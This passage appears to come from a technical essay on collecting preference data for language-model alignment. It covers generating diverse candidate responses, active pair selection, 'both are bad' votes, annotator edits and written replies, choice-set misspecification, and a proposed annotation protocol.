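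Even so, 40% of the sets contained no traditional response. The word "values" also directs the variety towards values, and may do little to vary length or technical level. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods for diversifying a small set of answers start to produce repeats when users keep asking for more, so asking for a longer list eventually stops helping.

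### What policies learned from the wider sets

To test whether wider sets help training, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of the PRISM dataset with the same prompts:

- four independent draws from one model, Llama 3.3 70B
- PRISM's original responses, drawn independently from 21 models
- four responses that Llama 3.3 70B generated together

The procedure followed the one described earlier for PRISM. A GPT-4o judge labelled the responses, and four methods moved two Llama models towards each value. *Prompt steering* puts ten chosen responses in the model's instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. The third method adds DPO to supervised fine-tuning, and the fourth replaces DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The same judge compared each tuned model with the original on 608 held-out prompts.

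The table shows the average win rate across both Llama models and the three methods that change the model's weights. A win rate of 50% means that tuning had no effect.

| Value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

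One model that generated its responses together beat independent draws from 21 models on every value. Zhang and colleagues say win rates rose from near chance to around 70–90%, which fits about two thirds of the 24 individual results. The full range was 55% to 96%, and most of the low figures were for secular-rational values, which the original models already expressed. The judge could also declare ties, which would pull win rates towards 50% if they were frequent on prompts unrelated to a value.

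Prompt steering produced smaller gains, except for self-expression. The jointly generated set did worse than PRISM's original responses in one of the 32 comparisons, where steering the smaller Llama towards survival values gave 43%, against 49% with the original responses.

The comparison between the two one-model datasets is the cleanest because the prompts and the model were the same. GRPO complicates it because the researchers had to tune the KL penalty separately to stop models from collapsing into refusals. For the smaller Llama and survival values, $\beta$ was 0.4 with independent draws but 0.1 with joint ones, and the weaker penalty let the policy move further. The improvement doesn't depend on this difference, since supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty and still raised the win rates for traditional values from 54–56% with PRISM's responses to 70–71%.

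GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, its accuracy was 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that its errors matter little here, because the question was whether a model could learn GPT-4o's preferences. That argument holds for the finding that independent draws failed, but it is weaker for the finding that joint draws succeeded, because a tuned model might learn to announce a value instead of giving a response that someone who holds the value would want. When the researchers steered the smaller Llama towards secular-rational values, it answered a question about organic food "from a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker, and a judge looking for rationality might reward those phrases.

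The experiment also tested tuned policies, not reward models. Even GRPO used the judge directly instead of a reward model, comparing each new response with one from the dataset. Wider candidate sets should help a reward model for the same reason, because they make the relevant features vary within comparisons, but nobody measured a reward model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the positive result weaker than the negative one because it covers only two dimensions of values.

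### Asking for probabilities too

*Verbalized sampling* asks the model to list several responses with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a program then drawing one response at random, using those probabilities as weights. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Verbalized Sampling* to counter the loss of variety that they attribute to annotators' preference for familiar text.

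There is good reason to let a program make the draw, because some models can state the right probabilities but don't follow them when choosing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines this problem and tests corrections, including giving the model its own measured frequencies and showing it 20 examples that match the target distribution.

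Sampling from the model's list by probability, though, can lose the variety that a candidate set needs. If the model lists a religious reply with a probability of 2%, the program will select it 2% of the time. Showing annotators the whole list makes more sense, and then the probabilities may not be needed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for all the answers with one that also asked for probabilities, using questions with many short answers. With up to 50 answers per question, Llama 8B covered 88.6% without probabilities and 89.8% with them, while GPT-4o covered 89.8% and 84.3%. When the instructions were in the system prompt, as in the original method, Llama covered 72.0% without probabilities and 79.2% with them, so probabilities helped, but the plain request in the user's prompt still did better. With only ten answers, coverage was below 50% under every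 prompt, so a short list leaves out many answers even when the model can produce a longer one.

Prompting changes a model's output but not the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) changed the model by restoring some of its layers to their state before instruction training. Given the same verbalized-sampling prompt as the other versions, the restored models produced the most varied answers in all three model families, and their precision stayed high. The ordinary models evidently gave some correct answers too little probability for the prompt to bring them out.

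### Assigning perspectives

Developers who know which kinds of response are missing can ask a model for them explicitly. Zhang and colleagues did this to prepare the responses for their survey, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote traditional responses that it rarely gave without being asked. But they kept only the dimension that worked best for each prompt, so the method may work less well on a dimension fixed in advance.

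*SimpleStrat* uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups and samples from the groups. Its motivating example is a model that chose "rock" 99 times out of 100 in rock paper scissors. The method improved coverage up to fivefold on questions with several known answers. A developer can easily list the three moves in that game, but it is much harder to list the kinds of comfort a grieving person might accept, and any kind left off the list will still be missing from the candidates.

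Prompting in another language might elicit some perspectives without naming them, since some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. A small Llama model asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access and saving time in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating responses in one language and translating them into another, but they didn't test this.

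### Choosing which responses to show

Generating a response usually costs less than having a person judge it, so a developer can create a large pool and show annotators only a few. If a model writes religious replies 2% of the time, 114 independent samples have a 90% chance of including at least one, but the developer still has to find it in the pool.

A *determinantal point process*, which Zhang and colleagues cite as an established form of negative correlation, selects a set with probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two responses with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, so a pair with a similarity of 0.3 is almost five times as likely to be selected as a pair with a similarity of 0.9. Used alone, the rule also favours nonsense, because nonsense resembles nothing else in the pool. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes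 DivPO, a method that keeps only responses that are both rare and of high quality. DivPO still depends on the quality score, and a reward model that underrates religious replies would filter them out.

*Active selection* chooses the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most. Researchers disagree about which pairs those are. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, because their outcomes are the most uncertain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with a large expected gap in quality.

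The Bradley–Terry model helps explain the disagreement. If the two responses differ by $\Delta f$ in some feature, and $p$ is the predicted chance that the first one wins, the information that the comparison gives about the feature's weight is

$$p(1-p)(\Delta f)^2,$$

which is the second derivative of the loss. Suppose the true weight is 2.

| Pair | Difference in the feature | Chance of winning | Information |
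|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.1 | 55% | 0.002 |
| Large difference and a clear favourite | 1 | 88% | 0.105 |
| Large difference, offset by another feature | 1 | 50% | 0.250 |

A near-tie is uninformative if the two responses are almost the same, but very informative if they are different and equally attractive, as a secular reply and an equally good religious one would be. Separating the effects of the two features also requires other pairs.

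A reward model can also predict a tie because its training data leave the right weights uncertain. Suppose half the plausible models give religious comfort a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2. For two replies that differ by one unit of religious comfort, their average prediction is 50%. Labelling that pair would provide about 0.47 bits of information about which models are right, whereas it would provide none if every plausible model predicted 50%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses this measure to choose its questions, although it compares sequences of actions, not written replies.

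Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of selection rules for chat responses. Thirty open models each responded to every UltraFeedback prompt. A group of small networks estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked a pair of responses, and a language model judged the pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows each model's gain on RewardBench 2 over the untrained starting point. The researchers treat differences below 2 points as noise.

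| How the pair was selected | Responses judged per prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 27.8 |
| Best of four, with another of the four | 4 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 31.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 33.9 |
| Always the same small and large model | 0 | 10.0 |

Random selection did well for reward models, and selecting the most uncertain pairs was not clearly better. The two-model pairs did worst for reward models but gave the best average results when the researchers trained policies directly with DPO. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that reward models need variety more than large gaps in quality. However, the two-model dataset also had no judge and always recorded the larger model as the winner, so a reward model could succeed in training by recognising that model's style.

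Selection also saved less data for reward models than for policies. With the best selection rules, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 randomly selected ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset.

None of these scores measures coverage, and choosing pairs by their difference in quality may even reduce it. This method tends to pair a strong response with a weak one, so two equally good responses of different kinds would seldom be paired. Melikidze and colleagues list explicit diversity constraints as future work.

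### New candidates from the current policy

A policy changes during training, so candidates from the original model become less representative of what it writes. Developers can sample new candidates from the current policy, collect new preferences and train again. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues proved that repeating these steps can improve on training with a fixed dataset. Their method adds a second policy for exploration, which in practice is a variant of the first. An early 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 34.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and beat many larger models. AlpacaEval 2 tests general chat quality, so this result doesn't show whether the method widened the range of responses.

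New rounds are better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. In the earlier example, overrating religious comfort led the policy to write religious replies 53% of the time. About 95% of new four-reply sets would include a religious reply, so annotators could correct the error. If religious comfort were underrated by the same amount, only about one new set in 675 would include a religious reply. Developers could avoid this problem by asking the current policy for several differing responses in each round. Zhang and colleagues suggest studying how best to collect preferences during use, but their dataset is fixed.

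### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used joint generation to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the five survey countries. Annotators chose one of four responses in each of two to four turns, based on their own opinions. In the first turn, Llama 3.3 70B generated three responses together, and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns, annotators wrote the prompts and the model generated all four responses together.

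Keeping the default answer is sensible because a model told to be diverse might otherwise omit the ordinary reply that many people want. But the researchers also told the model to keep default answers short and gave no such instruction for the other three. If default answers differ systematically in length from the others, a reward model could treat a preference for brevity as a preference about values.

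At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. Researchers can therefore roughly estimate how much people disagree about the same responses. The estimate is rough because if 60% of a population would choose a reply, the share among ten annotators could easily be anywhere from 30% to 90%. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which could help distinguish preferences about values from preferences about style.

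The shared prompts avoid some of the subjects on which people differ most. Llama was instructed to exclude politics and physical, mental and emotional health when writing them, so probably few of them resemble "I'm struggling with a loss." Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the guidelines encouraged them to discuss religion, family or politics. The published coverage figures come from the 60 survey prompts, so it is still unknown how many kinds of acceptable response the finished dataset contains.

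### What a wider set costs

A model prompted to express different values may caricature them. One of Llama's jointly generated replies to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told the model to leave out such openings, but the rest of a reply can still be stereotyped. Annotators may then reject a reply because it is a caricature, and the dataset would record that they rejected its viewpoint.

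The unusual responses may also be less appealing. Many survey participants chose the default answer, and the three responses written from assigned perspectives averaged only 13% of choices each in the United States and 22% in India. Weaker writing may not be the reason, but if religious replies are usually less well written than secular ones, a reward model could learn to penalize religious content instead of poor writing. Developers can reduce this risk by editing the candidates to a similar standard before anyone compares them.

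Candidates that differ more can also be harder to choose between. An annotator can quickly pick the warmer of two similar replies, but may hesitate between one that offers prayer and one that offers practical help. People will disagree more about such a pair, so the developer needs more annotators to estimate what share of people prefer each reply.

Finally, if annotators read more responses per prompt, they can cover fewer prompts with the same amount of reading. Suppose they can read 12,000 responses in total and rank every set they read. The table shows the number of comparisons between a religious and a secular reply, first when each reply is drawn independently with a 2% chance of being religious, then when every set contains exactly one religious reply.

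| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Mixed comparisons, independent draws | Mixed comparisons, one religious reply per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 235 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 706 | 9,000 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 1,646 | 10,500 |

How the candidates are generated matters far more here than how many there are. Moving from two responses to four triples the number of mixed comparisons under independent draws, while ensuring that each pair includes a religious reply multiplies it by about 25. With larger sets, the evidence also grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, because comparisons from one ranking are not independent. Using fewer prompts also provides less evidence about when religious comfort is welcome.

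Nobody appears to have tested this trade-off directly by fixing the annotation budget and varying the split. The nearest evidence is from Melikidze and colleagues, who found that judging four responses per prompt instead of two made no clear difference to the reward model, and that judging all 30 added 4 points for 15 times as many judgments. But every method used the same prompts and kept only one pair from each, so the extra judgments were used only to select that pair. Larger sets could do better in an experiment that kept the full rankings.

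## How can annotators be asked for the responses that are missing?

Besides choosing among the responses they see, annotators can reject them all, describe what they wanted instead, edit a response or write a new one. Rejecting and describing are quicker but mostly show that something is missing, while editing and writing supply new text that other people then have to judge. Datasets exist for all of these methods, but hardly anyone has measured how much the methods widen coverage.

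### Answers that are not on the list

Survey researchers have measured how much a fixed list of options can miss. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some people heard a list of five issues but could name a different one, while others answered in their own words.

| Answer | With the list | In their own words |
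|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| An issue not among the five | 8% | 43% |

People who heard the list could name something else, but few did. So an "other" button beside four candidate responses would probably miss much of what annotators would have wanted.

The closed question would also have given little sign of a problem. If everyone who didn't name an unlisted issue named one of the five, the economy received 61% of the answers within those five (35 out of 57) without the list and 63% (58 out of 92) with it. The list barely changed the economy's share among the five issues, but it hid most of the other answers. Similarly, comparisons among secular replies to the grieving user can be accurate without showing that some people wanted a different kind of reply.

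The wording of an option also affects how many people choose it. In January 2002, Pew asked people whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the question offered "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", 52% chose it, even though the war on terrorism is only part of foreign policy. So annotators' reaction to one religious reply is weak evidence of how they would react to religious comfort in general. But naming an issue is much easier than imagining a whole reply, so the size of these effects may not carry over to preference data.

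### Accepting and rejecting candidates

The least demanding method is to let annotators reject every candidate. Users of Chatbot Arena compare responses from two anonymous models and can vote for either one, for "tie" or for "both are bad". A vote for "both are bad" is an absolute judgment, even though Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons over scores because a large crowd is unlikely to share one grading standard.

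Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe this vote with a simple model. If a voter sees responses of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and accepts only those that reach a threshold $r$, then

$$\text{the voter chooses "both are bad" when } \max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

The vote is thus evidence of where the threshold of acceptability lies, which comparisons alone can't show. Under this model, a vote for one response means that it is acceptable, but the other response could be above or below the threshold. To find out whether both are acceptable, a developer has to ask about each response separately.

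Voters' threshold for an acceptable response also changes over time. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of the votes on average, and for the same pair of models its share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. Voters' judgments of which response was better were steadier, since the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

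The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The study identifies voters by network address, so it may sometimes treat several people as one. Across all the site's models, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the models had improved greatly. A developer who tracked only how often annotators rejected every candidate would have missed this improvement.

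Acceptability labels therefore need dates and a fixed point of comparison. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate each month's change in voters' harshness. Removing that change reduced the average trend for a model from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A dataset builder could make a similar correction by including the same few old responses in every annotation batch.

Some preference datasets let annotators reject both responses but don't use these rejections to find prompts that lack an acceptable response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid" and excluded those judgments. They offered no option for two equally good responses because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has three to five annotators per pair and drops the pair if any of them calls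 both responses invalid. If each annotator independently did this 5% of the time, the rule would remove 14% of pairs with three annotators and 23% of pairs with five. Dropping these pairs makes sense if the aim is a clear winner, but they would also be a good source of prompts that may need new responses.

Filtering for agreement can hide gaps as well. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators was 0.489 before filtering and 0.878 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In HelpSteer3-Preference, it was 0.890 after similar filtering. For each pair of responses, both datasets keep only the three judgments closest to each other. Suppose three annotators prefer a secular reply by 2, 2 and 3 points, and two devout annotators prefer a religious one by 3 points. The filter removes the devout annotators' judgments, so the preference for the secular reply looks unanimous.

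HelpSteer2-Preference helps measure acceptability because its annotators also rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Ratings and comparisons therefore provide different information, and an annotator who has read both responses can quickly rate and compare them.

### Describing what is missing

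Annotators' comments can tell developers what kind of response to add, but developers would do better to ask "What would you rather have read?" than "Why did you choose this one?" One PRISM participant, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, complained after a conversation that "it was missing asking me questions", which describes a kind of response the participant wanted and didn't get. In Community Alignment, annotators explained why they had chosen a particular response, and one praised its "measured advice" about child development, which the dataset already contained.

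Comments cost more to collect than votes. Community Alignment paid its annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and had people audit the explanations for quality. PRISM collected comments once per conversation, which is cheaper but makes it harder to tell which prompt a complaint refers to.

The available evidence doesn't show that comments improve reward models. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one model to write an annotator's justification before naming the better response, and another to name the better response directly. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second 90.0. But those justifications explained choices between two existing responses, and the benchmark tests the same kind of choice, so we can't tell from this result whether comments about missing responses would help.

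Longer comments may still lack suggestions. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful a response was, and trained a model to write similar feedback. Much of the model's feedback described a response without saying how to improve it, and the researchers could act on only about two comments in ten. If the human comments were similar, annotators need explicit instructions to say what they would change.

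### Editing a response

An edit shows exactly what an annotator would change. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes preference data for questions about images, where annotators could correct mistakes in the response they chose. The report's reason is that such questions leave little room for inaccuracy.

HelpSteer3 contains a larger set of edits, covering 14,461 responses. One group of annotators wrote feedback, and a separate group revised the responses to follow it. The average response grew from 1,643 to 1,813 characters, mostly because edits made coding responses 35% longer.

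Two of the project's rules limited how much these edits could add to coverage. First, the researchers left out responses that most annotators called "not helpful", because these needed a complete rewrite, even though prompts with unhelpful responses are the most likely to lack an acceptable answer. Second, the researchers treated an edit as bad if it followed the editor's own opinion instead of the feedback. They had those responses edited again, and used the bad versions as losing examples when training a reward model for edits. This is a sensible way to teach a model to follow feedback, but if an editor had added religious comfort that no commenter requested, the reward model would have learned to score the addition lower.

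Editing works best when a response is already close to what someone wants. For example, an annotator could easily replace an assumption that the user is religious with a question about their faith. But turning a list of practical tips into a prayer would mean replacing almost every sentence, so the annotator could just as well write a new response.

### Writing responses independently

OpenAssistant is the best-known preference dataset written by people. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to the dataset, which has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, or almost three per message. The conversations branch, so several replies can follow the same prompt. People who write separately are less likely than one model to repeat the same idea, although volunteers for such a project may resemble each other.

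Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAssistant's annotators as unrepresentative and its text as mostly English and Spanish. HelpSteer2-Preference cites earlier work in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on OpenAssistant scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hard chat questions, where guessing would score 50%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. HelpSteer3-Preference attributes OpenAssistant's low quality partly to limited checks on annotators. Since the datasets differ in their prompts, annotators and checks, the comparison doesn't show that human writing was the problem.

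The number of writers needed to collect a response depends on the share of people who would think to write it, which may be far smaller than the share who would accept it. If 20% of people would write a religious reply to the grieving user, 11 independent writers have at least a 90% chance of producing one. If 20% would accept such a reply but only 5% would write it, it would take 45 writers to have the same chance.

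Some people won't write anything when asked for a response. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* notes that people skip open questions more often than closed ones, both online and by phone. If people who dislike writing also want different replies, a dataset of written responses will under-represent the replies they want.

### The best of what the writer thought of

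A written response is only the best of what came to the writer's mind, which may not be their ideal. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has a cheap pack in dull packaging and an expensive one in flashy packaging with fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes the shopper considered both, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

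The *choice set* is the set of options a person chose among. Suppose a writer thought of two replies, a secular one they would score at 1 and a cliché they would score at 0, and submitted the secular one. A developer wants to know whether the writer would score a religious reply at 2 or at 0. With the true choice set, which doesn't include a religious reply, the usual formula gives the secular reply a 73% chance of being submitted in either case, so the developer learns nothing about the religious reply's score.

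Now suppose the developer wrongly assumes that the writer also considered a religious reply. The chance of submitting the secular reply becomes

$$\frac{e^1}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.24 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{e^1}{e^0 + e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.58,$$

depending on whether the religious reply's score is 2 or 0. Each submission then counts as evidence of about 2.35 to 1 that the writer doesn't value religious comfort. Ten people who simply didn't think of it would raise this to about 5,200 to 1.

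Freedman and colleagues divided mistakes about the choice set into five classes and tested them in simulation. A simulated person showed a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred from the route what the person valued. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Class | Did the person have the best option? | The robot's mistake | Average regret |
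|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so many mistakes were harmless. Swapping the true and assumed choice sets turns A1 into A2 and reverses the sign of the regret, so their regrets cancel out on average when the two classes are equally common.

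B3 is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. In one example, the person had only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that every alternative was shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. Similarly, a writer might think of only two clumsy replies to the grieving user and submit the better one. If the developer records it as the winner over four polished candidates the writer never saw, the reward model will learn to reward clumsiness.

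Researchers disagree about which mistake to risk. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes the harmless A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. They imagine someone whose best attempt at guiding a robot arm still spills most of a cup of coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have carried the cup perfectly, it may become certain they wanted to spill the coffee. If it assumes too few options, at worst it learns nothing.

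The first recommendation comes from average results over randomly generated choice sets, while the second concerns the worst case. The second seems safer for written responses, because writers will often overlook a response they would have preferred. A developer can avoid most of the problem by asking for an explicit comparison because, as Freedman and colleagues point out, the choice set is then the options being compared.

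### Turning new responses into training pairs

When an annotator edits the chosen response, a developer can rank the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected response third, which turns one comparison into three training pairs. Because an edit leaves most of the response unchanged, the pair containing the edited and chosen versions also gives the reward model fairly direct evidence about what changed.

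The ranking is correct only if every edit is an improvement. In a small test for HelpSteer3, three people compared an ordinary response with one from a system that used trained feedback and edit models, for each of 50 prompts. The researchers left out six prompts for which at least one person called both responses invalid. The edited version was better for 16 of the remaining prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. Human editors may do better, but they make mistakes too. If people would prefer an edit only 60% of the time, automatically recording it as the winner exaggerates its advantage.

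The reward model might also learn to recognise human writing. Two of the three pairs contain one human-edited response, which always wins. A reward model could rank both pairs correctly by detecting the editor's style, and would then underrate equally good responses from the policy. Length can be a similar shortcut, as with HelpSteer3's coding edits.

HelpSteer3-Preference reports a similar flaw in RewardBench, where correct mathematical answers appear in a box and incorrect ones follow a heading, so the formatting reveals the winner. Llama 3's image data could create the opposite clue, because Meta also had language models insert subtle errors into good responses and used the results as losers. It isn't known how strongly reward models pick up human style from responses that people edited or wrote.

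Developers can reduce the risk by having other people judge the new responses without knowing where they came from, so that human writing sometimes loses. They can also have a model rewrite all the candidates in a common style. The original writer should check the rewritten version, since a personal prayer may lose its value if it sounds like a chatbot.

### Adding responses that nobody wrote

Forty people might write forty replies, too many for annotators to compare at once. *Generative social choice*, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues proposed in 2023, reduces such a collection to a few representative texts. It uses a language model to write new options from what people have said, whereas ordinary voting rules choose from a fixed list.

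The model predicts how much each person would value a given text, and it writes a text that a group of people would all value. Suppose the developer wants five replies to represent the 40 writers. The model looks for a reply that even the least satisfied member of some group of eight would value highly. It then counts those eight as represented and repeats the process with the remaining 32 until it has five replies.

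If the model did both tasks perfectly, the result would meet a formal standard of fairness. Under this standard, there can be no group of eight people who all value the same alternative reply at or above some level, but who each value the reply representing them below that level.

The new text can differ from everything the writers submitted. If some people wrote religious replies and others objected to a stranger assuming they were religious, the model might write a reply asking whether faith is a help. The method was first used to summarise people's opinions, so applying it to chatbot replies would extend it. It also relies on the model's predictions of what people will like, which could be wrong for devout users, for example, so people still need to judge the results.

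### A possible protocol

The following protocol is a design inferred from this evidence, not an established method.

1. **Write first.** Before seeing any candidates, each annotator writes the reply they would want, or describes it in a sentence.
2. **Compare.** The annotator ranks four candidates, which appear in random order.
3. **Mark acceptability.** The annotator marks each candidate as acceptable or unacceptable. A few candidates stay the same in every batch so that the developer can detect changing standards.
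4. **Add an alternative.** The annotator says whether any candidate is as good as the reply they had in mind. If none is, they submit that reply, revise it, or edit a candidate.
5. **Ask other people.** After putting the new responses into a common style, the developer mixes them with existing candidates. New annotators then rank them and mark their acceptability.

Survey research supports having annotators write their own reply before they read the candidates. Pew reports that people answering an open question are much more likely to mention ideas from related closed questions if those came first. An annotator who had just read four secular replies might therefore write another secular one. Writing first could also bias the comparison, because people may favour candidates that resemble their own reply. The developer could check for this by having a random half of the annotators skip the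 writing step.

The fourth step partly solves the choice-set problem, because once annotators have read the four candidates, the developer knows they considered those as well as their own reply. Annotators may still prefer their own reply because they wrote it, which is another reason to have other people judge it.

Suppose 40 people follow the first four steps for "I'm struggling with a loss", and six of them submit religious replies. The developer adds one of these to three secular candidates and shows the set to 30 new annotators. If each annotator ranks all four, this gives 90 comparisons between religious and secular comfort. If 12 of the annotators find the religious reply acceptable, the estimated acceptance rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 58%. The reply would meet a 20% acceptance standard, but 30 judgments are too few to tell whether it meets a majority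 standard. The developer could also apply the methods described earlier to the 40 written replies to estimate how many kinds of response are still missing.

Writing would be the most expensive part. If each reply takes five minutes, 40 replies take 3.3 hours, which costs about $93 to $300 at Community Alignment's rates. Covering all 2,582 of that dataset's shared prompts would cost between $240,000 and $775,000, so most developers would have to choose a sample. Prompts whose candidates annotators often reject are an obvious place to start, but the sample should also include some random prompts, because people may accept every candidate without realising they would have preferred something else.

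Chatbot Arena has tested acceptability votes on a large scale, and the correction for changing standards worked on its data. The evidence for writing first comes from opinion polls, not from annotation of chatbot responses. The later steps are even less certain because rewriting a response might not hide its origin, or might remove what made it worth adding. It is also unclear whether the written replies would include many acceptable kinds that a model wouldn't produce when asked for several different responses. If they didn't, developers could spend the money on judgments instead.
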